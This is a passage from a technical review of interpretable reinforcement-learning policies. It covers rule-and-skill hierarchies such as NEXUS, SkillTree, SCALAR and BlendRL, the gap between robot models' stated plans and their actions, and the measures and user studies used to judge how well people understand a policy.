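All of this depends on a detector that finds the objects. The team simulated an unreliable one by making it miss objects 10% of the time and adding random position errors of about three pixels. When they added these errors only after training, every agent got much worse at Seaquest, though the two versions with rules still picked up a fair number of divers. NEXUS lost little when it was also trained with the errors. In Kangaroo, the errors seemed to help, perhaps because they made the agents explore more.

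### Fewer checks, but for a different question

The rule-based Seaquest policy has four rules with four conditions in total, and a decision takes three checks on average. The mixed policy has two rules with three conditions and needs 2.5 checks. Emunds and colleagues calculated 23.56 checks for NUDGE's 16 rules, so NEXUS looks almost ten times simpler.

The two policies' rules don't cover the same decisions, however. NUDGE's two surfacing rules have exactly the conditions of NEXUS's first rule, low oxygen or a full submarine. NUDGE's other 14 rules deal with aiming, dodging and steering towards divers. NEXUS hardly simplifies these decisions, but moves them into networks, which the rule count doesn't include.

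Working out one joystick move by hand would take the three checks and then a pass through a network with three layers of 64 units. With about 180 inputs and 18 outputs, that pass requires roughly 20,000 multiplications. The explanation for why the submarine is surfacing is shorter in NEXUS than in NUDGE, but NEXUS has no readable explanation for why it went up and left, whereas in NUDGE a reader can at least point to a rule.

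The figure of 2.5 checks for the mixed policy is also misleading, because in most steps the checks only narrow the choice. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cover only the rules, and leave for future work a study of whether people understand the agents.

### A decision tree over numbered skills

NEXUS needs a person to name the skills. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead extracts them from recordings of robot arms, then trains a decision tree to choose among them.

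They first cut the recordings into short segments of equal length. An encoder network turns each segment into a list of numbers $z$, and the method replaces $z$ with the nearest entry in a table of $K$ learned entries, $e_1, \dots, e_K$. A second network then tries to reproduce the recorded actions from the robot's state and that entry:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert, \qquad a_t = \pi_{\text{low}}(s_t, e_k)$$

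Training adjusts the table and both networks together, so segments with similar behaviour tend to share an entry. Each entry is one skill. The team used 16 skills for two environments and eight for the third.

For a new task, a tree chooses a skill, the low-level network carries it out for a fixed number of steps, and the tree chooses again. During training, the tree is soft, like those of Silva and colleagues. It is trained both to earn reward and to stay close to the choices typical in the recordings. The second goal keeps it from trying skills at random, which matters because the robot earns reward only when it completes a subtask.

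Wen and colleagues then distilled the soft tree into an ordinary one with one feature per test. The distilled tree did better when the distillation data included only the more successful attempts. The table gives the average number of subtasks completed out of four, both in the kitchen and in CALVIN, another set of robot-arm tasks. SPiRL is an earlier method with neural networks at both levels, and the plain tree learned by imitating it.

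| Method | Kitchen, task 1 | Kitchen, task 2 | CALVIN | Office cleaning | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 1.48 | none |
| Plain decision tree | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 949–998 |
| SkillTree, soft | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 64 |
| SkillTree, distilled from the best attempts | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 64 |

The distilled tree did about as well as the neural method or better, and far better than the plain tree. The difference in the trees' sizes mainly reflects the limits that Wen and colleagues chose. They allowed the plain tree a depth of ten, or at most 1,024 leaves, and SkillTree a depth of six, or at most 64, and both trees nearly reached their limits. The results still show that 64 leaves are enough to control these robots if each leaf selects a skill.

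An even smaller tree may be enough. On the first kitchen task, a tree of depth three completed 3.03 subtasks on average. It has at most eight leaves, so it can use no more than half of the 16 skills. It also ignores the 30 of its 60 inputs that describe the task, which never help with a decision. Someone can confirm this by looking at the tree, but would have to run tests to confirm it for a network.

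But the tree's output is a number, such as skill 11. To find out what the numbers meant, the team held each skill fixed and recorded which subtasks the robot completed. Different skills favoured different subtasks, but the skills and subtasks didn't match one to one. A reader can therefore follow a path through the tree from the positions of the arm and the kettle to a skill, but needs a chart of success rates to learn what that skill usually achieves.

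### Planning with skills

NEXUS's rules and SkillTree's tests don't refer to what should happen later. The condition "a diver is available" explains why the agent starts a rescue now, but not what the rescue is for. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each skill by what it requires and what it changes, so that a planner can order them.

For example, making an iron pickaxe requires a crafting table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and enough wood, iron and coal. Doing so uses up some of the materials and gives the player the pickaxe. A language model, GPT-5 in these experiments, writes such descriptions from a game's manual, along with code for each skill's reward. The planner works backward from the goal to find a sequence of skills, and reinforcement learning trains a network for each skill.

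The plan shows which later steps the agent's current action serves. The agent is collecting wood because it needs a table, which it needs for a pickaxe, which it needs for mining.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested SCALAR on two versions of Craftax, a fast reimplementation and extension of Crafter. In the simpler version, it found a diamond in 88.2% of games, compared with 46.9% for the best ordinary agent. In the full version, it reached an area called the Gnomish Mines in 9.1% of games, while the ordinary agents never did.

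The language model's descriptions were often wrong. It estimated that getting a diamond would take 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. SCALAR corrects such errors by showing the language model recordings of the first successful attempts. Without this step, the success rate for diamonds fell to 67.3%. The method can also adapt to rule changes after training. When the researchers raised the cost of a crafting table from two wood to three, success dropped to 0.7%, but recovered to 86.7% once the language model had revised its description.

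These recordings have to cover the whole attempt, because a skill can make up for a mistake in its own description. Suppose a pickaxe takes three iron, but the description says two, so the plan provides only two. Occasionally there is iron nearby, and the network for "make iron pickaxe" mines the third piece and succeeds. Someone who saw only the start and end would conclude that two iron are enough, and would miss that the skill also mined iron, which neither its name nor its description mentions.

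SCALAR checks in the game that a skill has achieved its intended effect, but it doesn't check its description of what the skill uses up. Training discourages waste mostly indirectly, because a skill that uses too much makes later skills fail. SCALAR also moves on to the next skill once the current one succeeds 30% of the time, so a step in the plan can be far from reliable.

A plan can also leave out something useful. Ordinary agents entered the dungeon in up to 96.5% of games, compared with 58.4% for SCALAR's main version. Fighting zombies isn't a requirement for entering the dungeon, so SCALAR didn't practise it, while the ordinary agents earned reward for fighting and became better at surviving. The order of skills is also fixed, so SCALAR looks for the entrance to the mines only after killing eight orcs, although a sensible player would do both at once.

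### Mixing rules and a network at every step

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combined rules and networks in another way. A set of logic rules and a neural policy each propose probabilities for the joystick settings, and BlendRL mixes them:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(s)\, \pi_{\text{net}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \beta(s)\big)\, \pi_{\text{rules}}(a \mid s)$$

A second set of rules sets $\beta$. In Kangaroo, these rules favour the network when a monkey or a coconut is close and the logic when nothing is around. The logic therefore finds the way to the ladder, while the network dodges and punches. Training adjusts the weights of the rules along with the network. An extra term in the objective discourages the agent from relying on only the logic or only the network.

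People can read when the network takes over, but not what goal its actions serve, because it learns from the game's score instead of a separate goal. Mixing the network's action probabilities with those of the rules can also hide the reason for an action. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5. The network gives "punch" a probability of 0.6 and "left" 0.4, while the rules give "up" 0.6 and "left" 0.4. The mixture gives "left" 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each, so "left" becomes the most likely move even though it was the top choice of neither the network nor the rules.

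BlendRL performs best of these designs in Atari. Shindo and colleagues found that it beat ordinary neural agents and several symbolic ones on Kangaroo, Seaquest and Donkey Kong. When Emunds and colleagues tested it against NEXUS, it picked up more divers on average in Seaquest, 15.8 in the normal game and 55.6 without enemies, though its results varied a lot between runs. It also reached the top of the level in Kangaroo with and without threats.

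Emunds and colleagues attribute much of its success on the simplified games, like that of NUDGE, to logic that people supplied. The instructions that Shindo and colleagues gave GPT-4o support this. They included sentences such as "Go up to rescue if full divers are collected", so GPT-4o was largely translating rules that people had already thought of.

### Robots that state the next subtask

Some robot designers use subtasks written in ordinary language instead of rules like those in NEXUS. Vision-language-action models are large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. *π0.5* (2025) presents one that first infers the next subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then predicts actions based on it. People can read the subtask and step in if it is wrong.

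But the robot may not do what its written plan describes. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls this mismatch between the plan and the physical result of the robot's actions a "faithfulness gap". It argues that the plan is often correct, or easy to correct, and that the main difficulty is getting the robot to follow it.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the words matter. A simulated robot receives an instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and writes a few sentences about the scene and its next movement before each set of ten actions. The team changed the object named in the instruction, in the robot's text or in both, and ran 600 attempts for each combination.

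| Instruction | Robot's text | Success, compared with normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 20.8 points lower |
| Wrong | Wrong | 85.8 points lower |
| Wrong | Correct | 38.0 points lower |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, replacing the wrong text with correct text raised success by 47.8 points, with improvement on all ten tasks. The text therefore influences the actions but doesn't fully control them. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the actual shortfall was much larger. The instruction also reaches the part of the model that chooses actions, so the robot can depart from its own text.

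This result comes from one model on tasks where only the wording shows the goal. In tasks where the scene makes the goal clearer, wrong text did less harm. Other models behave differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a study that gave a robot model called GraspVLA text and instructions that disagreed. The model completed the task described in the text in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instructions.

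Training a model to act better doesn't necessarily make its written reasoning more accurate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examined a driving model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the written reasoning matched each scene. The planned routes often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

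Foutter and colleagues also explain why checking that the text is consistent with the action doesn't show that the text controls it. A model could write "the lane is blocked, so change lanes" and then change lanes because of something else in the image. Testing for control requires changing the text and seeing whether the car follows. If "keep lane" becomes "turn right", the car should turn right. Such tests are usually impractical during training, so the team trained a second model to score consistency and used the scores as a reward. In unusual artificial scenes, the resulting driving model responded 1.6 times as well to changes as an existing model did.

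### Whether a skill does what its name suggests

In the rule-based version of NEXUS, the rules determine which skill network gets control, so the stated choice does govern what happens next. But a skill's name can still fail to match its behaviour, because each skill network receives the whole object list, and calling one "fight" doesn't limit what it does.

The reward for "fight" doesn't quite match its name either. After Emunds and colleagues' corrections, the skill earns 1 whenever the score rises and loses 1 when the submarine is destroyed, but the score also rises when the submarine delivers divers or surfaces with oxygen left. "Surface" earns 0.1 for refilling the oxygen tank and nothing for delivering divers, even though the rules also use it for deliveries. One trip to the surface usually does both, so the agent plays well, but someone who took the names literally would be wrong about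 what each skill learned to do.

Emunds and colleagues judged whether the agents had learned a skill by how much of that skill's reward they earned. This measure can't show whether the reward matches the skill's name, because a "fight" network that gained points by delivering divers would also look successful. Holding one skill fixed, as Wen and colleagues did, is a better test. In Seaquest, one could run "fight" alone with six divers aboard and count how often the submarine surfaces.

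Even if a skill's reward matches its name, the skill can learn the wrong behavior, as Langosco and colleagues' agent did when it learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. If divers usually appeared in certain places during training, "rescue" might learn to go there rather than to look for divers. A Pong skill named "return the ball" could likewise use the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle, and the rules that select the skill would look the same.

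Wen and colleagues suggest making the low-level policy explainable too. That may be practical for narrow skills such as "surface", which mostly involves going up and avoiding whatever is in the way. "Fight" would be harder, because it would need the same rules for aiming and dodging that made NUDGE's policy so long.

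## How the interpretability of policies is measured, and whether people understand them

Emunds and colleagues report 3 condition checks per decision for NEXUS and 23.56 for NUDGE. Other researchers count a policy's leaves or bytes, or time how long a computer takes to prove something about it. All of these measures are stand-ins for human understanding, which researchers seldom test directly. Only 16 of the 74 papers in one survey of explainable reinforcement learning included a user study, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

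### Counting parts and counting steps

The simplest measure is size. Ringer and Tokic count the leaves of a decision tree, because that number stays the same however the tree is written down. But they warn that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its tests use quantities that people understand. They say user studies are still needed to show which measures reflect how well people understand a tree.

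Size also overstates the work behind one decision, since each decision follows a single path. Decision path length is the average number of conditions checked to reach one decision. If leaf $\ell$ lies $d_\ell$ tests below the top of the tree, and a share $p_\ell$ of all decisions end there, the decision path length is

$$\bar{d} = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, d_\ell$$

Here is a small, made-up tree for Pong:

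1. If the ball is moving away, stay.
2. Otherwise, if the ball is above the paddle, move up.
3. Otherwise, if the ball is below the paddle, move down.
4. Otherwise, stay.

The tree is unbalanced, with four leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. Suppose the ball is moving away 50% of the time, approaching above the paddle 20%, approaching below it 20%, and approaching level with it 10%. Then

$$\bar{d} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.8$$

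If every leaf had equal weight, the average path length would be 2.25. If we count only the time when the ball is approaching, when a mistake can lose a point, it is 2.6. The average therefore depends on which states the agent meets as well as on the tree. NUDGE's figure of 23.56 is calculated with equal weight for all 16 rules, so the average in real play could be quite different.

Size and path length can rank policies in opposite orders. Among the paddle-following trees compared earlier, one with 31 leaves needs 11.2 tests on average, while one with 46 leaves needs 3.8. Neither measure can compare a tree with a neural network, which has no tests or leaves.

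### Forty thousand policies written out as plain programs

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures of interpretability that work for any kind of policy. The policy's size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading all of it, and the time a computer takes to choose one action is a proxy for the effort of working out that action.

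The study distilled trained neural agents into 15 kinds of simpler policy: a linear policy, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four sizes of small network. The tasks were eight classic control exercises such as cart-pole, four simulated robots, and four Atari games with object lists as input. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies, but only about 400 were for Atari.

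Timing these policies directly would be misleading because a computer can multiply a whole table of weights in one fast operation. When timed this way, policies of the same kind got almost the same score whatever their size. Kohler and colleagues make a similar criticism of Luo and colleagues' speed comparison of logic rules and neural policies, because the two may run in very different ways.

Their solution was to "unfold" every policy into a plain Python program that does one elementary step after another, as a person would. One example is a linear policy for Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With $x$ as the car's position and $v$ as its velocity, the program computes three scores and picks the action with the highest:

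$$z_{\text{left}} = 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$$

$$z_{\text{coast}} = -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63$$

$$z_{\text{right}} = -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$$

Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, the scores for a car moving right at $v = 0.01$ are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. In both cases, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds up speed. Choosing an action takes six multiplications, a few additions and two comparisons.

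On the classic control tasks, trees ran faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues count this as support for their method because it fits both earlier user studies, which favoured trees, and Lipton's point that a compact network may be easier to take in as a whole than a deep tree. But they didn't test their scores on people. Running time probably understates how much harder a network is to follow by hand, because multiplying two decimals is about as easy as comparing them for a computer but harder for a person.

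The researchers then trained a model to predict both scores from facts about each task. The number of state dimensions (the inputs to the policy) was the strongest predictor, with 81% of the total importance for predicting time and 36% for predicting size. This is partly by construction, because a linear policy needs a coefficient for every combination of input and action. Pong has 20 inputs and six actions, so its policy needs 120 coefficients, while Seaquest has 180 inputs and 18 actions, so its policy needs 3,240. With only 16 tasks, it is also difficult to separate the effect of the number of inputs from that of everything else that makes a game hard.

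Fairly simple policies solved Pong, defined as scoring at least 14, and more complicated ones did worse. A tree had the best balance of score and simplicity in Pong, but a small network had the best balance in the spacecraft-landing task, so no one kind of policy was best everywhere. No policy reached the 2,000 points needed to solve Seaquest.

Kohler and colleagues showed that the small policies they distilled don't solve Seaquest, but they did not test whether a somewhat larger readable policy could. Their trees had at most 128 nodes and their networks at most two layers of 16 units, and they repeated each distillation only five times for Atari, compared with 50 for classic control. Luo and colleagues' hard-to-read formulas averaged more than 2,000 points in their own Seaquest tests.

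### Questions that are cheap for trees and costly for networks

We can also measure interpretability by how hard it is to answer a question about a decision, instead of by counting parts or steps. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) does this for models with yes-or-no inputs and two possible outputs. One question it covers is how few inputs would have to change to flip the output.

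Suppose a decision tree controls whether the submarine in Seaquest surfaces. The tree first tests whether oxygen is low, and if it is, the submarine surfaces. Otherwise the tree tests whether six divers are aboard, and if they aren't, the submarine stays down. If they are, the tree tests whether an enemy is close, and the submarine surfaces only if none is.

At the moment oxygen is fine, the submarine isn't full and an enemy is close, so it stays down. To find the smallest change that would make it surface, a program works upwards from the leaves. A "surface" leaf costs 0 and a "stay down" leaf costs infinity. The cost of each test $u$ is

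$$c(u) = \min\{\, c(\text{branch the current state takes}),\; 1 + c(\text{other branch}) \,\}$$

| Test | Branch the current state takes | Other branch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy close? | ∞ | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Six divers aboard? | ∞ | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Oxygen low? | 2 | 1 + 0 | 1 |

The answer is one change: oxygen runs low. A tree with 1,000 tests needs only 1,000 such calculations, as long as no path tests the same input twice.

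For neural networks, this question is NP-complete, so no method can answer it quickly for every network unless P = NP. If P = NP, every puzzle whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. Trying every way to change ten of 180 yes-or-no inputs would take about 7.6 quadrillion runs of the network.

The table gives results for four questions. "Fast" means the time to answer a question grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

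| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to alter it? | fast | fast | hard |
| Are these particular inputs enough to settle it? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | fast | hard | hard |

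Every question is easier to answer for trees than for networks, but neither trees nor linear models are easier overall than the other. The third question is hard even for trees. The procedure for shortening a path that Izza and colleagues studied is fast because it only has to find a set of conditions from which nothing more can be dropped, even if a smaller set exists. Under some further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also prove that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

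These results are for the worst case, and questions about a particular network may be much easier to answer. "Fast" is also relative to the size of the model, so the results put a tree with a million tests in the same category as one with ten. A tree may need to be far larger than a network that does the same job, as the leaf counts for comparing two coordinates showed. A program may also find an answer in a tree that a person reading it would miss.

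Verification time is a related measure. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions per task about whether any state in a certain range would lead the policy to choose an action in a certain range. They counted only questions where the answer was no, because that answer proves a policy safe. Among small networks, verification time rose roughly exponentially as policies got slower or larger.

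They left trees out because verifying trees takes different software and the times would not be comparable. They make the same objection to earlier claims that trees are more interpretable because solvers verify them faster. Verification time may therefore help rank networks, but it is weak evidence of whether people find trees easier to understand.

### Tracing a decision by hand

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a decision list and a simplified neural network. A decision list is a tree in which every test either gives an action or leads to the next test. The participants worked out what each policy would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was.

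Participants rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and took significantly less time with them. The published statistics imply large effects. After allowing for differences between people, the type of policy accounts for about 58% of the variation in ratings. Ranking the three policies by time also gave nearly the same order across participants, with an agreement of 0.87, where 1 means everyone had the same order. Compared with the network, the tree had the clearer advantage in ratings and the list in speed.

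Silva and colleagues made the network in this study far simpler than a real one, reducing its weights to two values and removing its activation functions to make the arithmetic tolerable. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The gap would therefore probably be larger with a full network, but the study didn't measure that. It also compared ratings and speed, not how often people worked out the right action.

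People can trace a policy correctly without understanding it. Qian and colleagues asked 50 participants to work out which action a decision tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. One of their four questions gives feature values that fit a tree Qian and Zhao (2025) had published a year earlier in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. That tree tests whether feature 12 (6,892.513 in the question) is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 (765.015) is at most 2,304.729, then whether feature 2 (6,187.522) is at most 6,694.608. All three are true, so the answer is action 7.

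These three features have no known meaning, like the inputs to the equations discussed earlier, so even perfect accuracy would show only that people can follow the steps. The more recent paper also prints its trees cut to a depth of three but reports returns from the full trees, so a reader who understands a printed tree still hasn't seen the whole policy that produced those returns.

### From one decision to a whole game

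Predicting the next action is easy to test, but *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that it explains little when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Small errors also add up. Someone who predicts each action correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, has a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right and a 0.6% chance of getting a hundred in a row right, which covers less than seven seconds of play in Seaquest.

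Knowing an agent's goal may be enough, since people rarely need to predict every joystick move. Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations help people identify that goal. They trained four neural agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw a game situation with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and picked which of the four goals it had. Participants did this four times for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

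| Explanation | Correct goal | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers per explanation, chance could easily move a score by about four points, so accuracy with the two explanations of the next action was not clearly better than guessing. The forecast of rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because only that agent expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance.

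People were poor judges of how much they had learned. They felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often with the description. When they were very confident in an answer based on the description, they did slightly worse than chance. Studies that rely on ratings of trust or clarity, as many do, could therefore favour an explanation that leaves people mistaken.

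None of these explanations was a readable policy, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with a tree or a set of rules. But it does suggest that working out one action is not enough to understand a policy. Participants who read a description of the next action had everything they would have got from tracing a tree correctly, except the conditions along the path. Those conditions might help a good deal, since "a ghost is close, so go left" hints that the agent is trying to survive, while "go left" alone does not. A reader can also try a tree on many states, whereas the participants saw one situation at a time.

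Kohler and colleagues considered whole episodes by adding up the running time of every decision. The trade-off between score and simplicity stayed the same. But this total only measures the work needed to trace an entire game, and someone could do that work without noticing what the agent was trying to achieve.

Fault-finding is a more practical test, because there is a right answer and people usually have to follow the agent over many steps to find it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people tried to identify why an agent had failed in a modified version of Crafter, where it had to gather ingredients and use devices to complete a recipe. Of the participants, 37 received explanations and 33 did not. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with some knowledge of computing looked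 for the event that made a simulated driving agent change its behaviour. They thought aloud, so the researchers could follow how they searched as well as what they concluded.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest testing explanations for people who work alongside an agent by measuring how well the team does its task and how often the partners get in each other's way. A team can do well without any explanation, so such a study needs a comparison group that gets none.

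They also suggest asking people to predict the agent's next sub-goal, which covers more of an episode than the next action and less than the overall goal. However, researchers have no agreed way to determine an ordinary agent's true sub-goal. Hierarchical agents such as NEXUS make this easier because they record which skill is active, so a prediction of "surface" can be checked against the record. Researchers would still need to check what the submarine does next, since a skill's name may not match what its network has learned.
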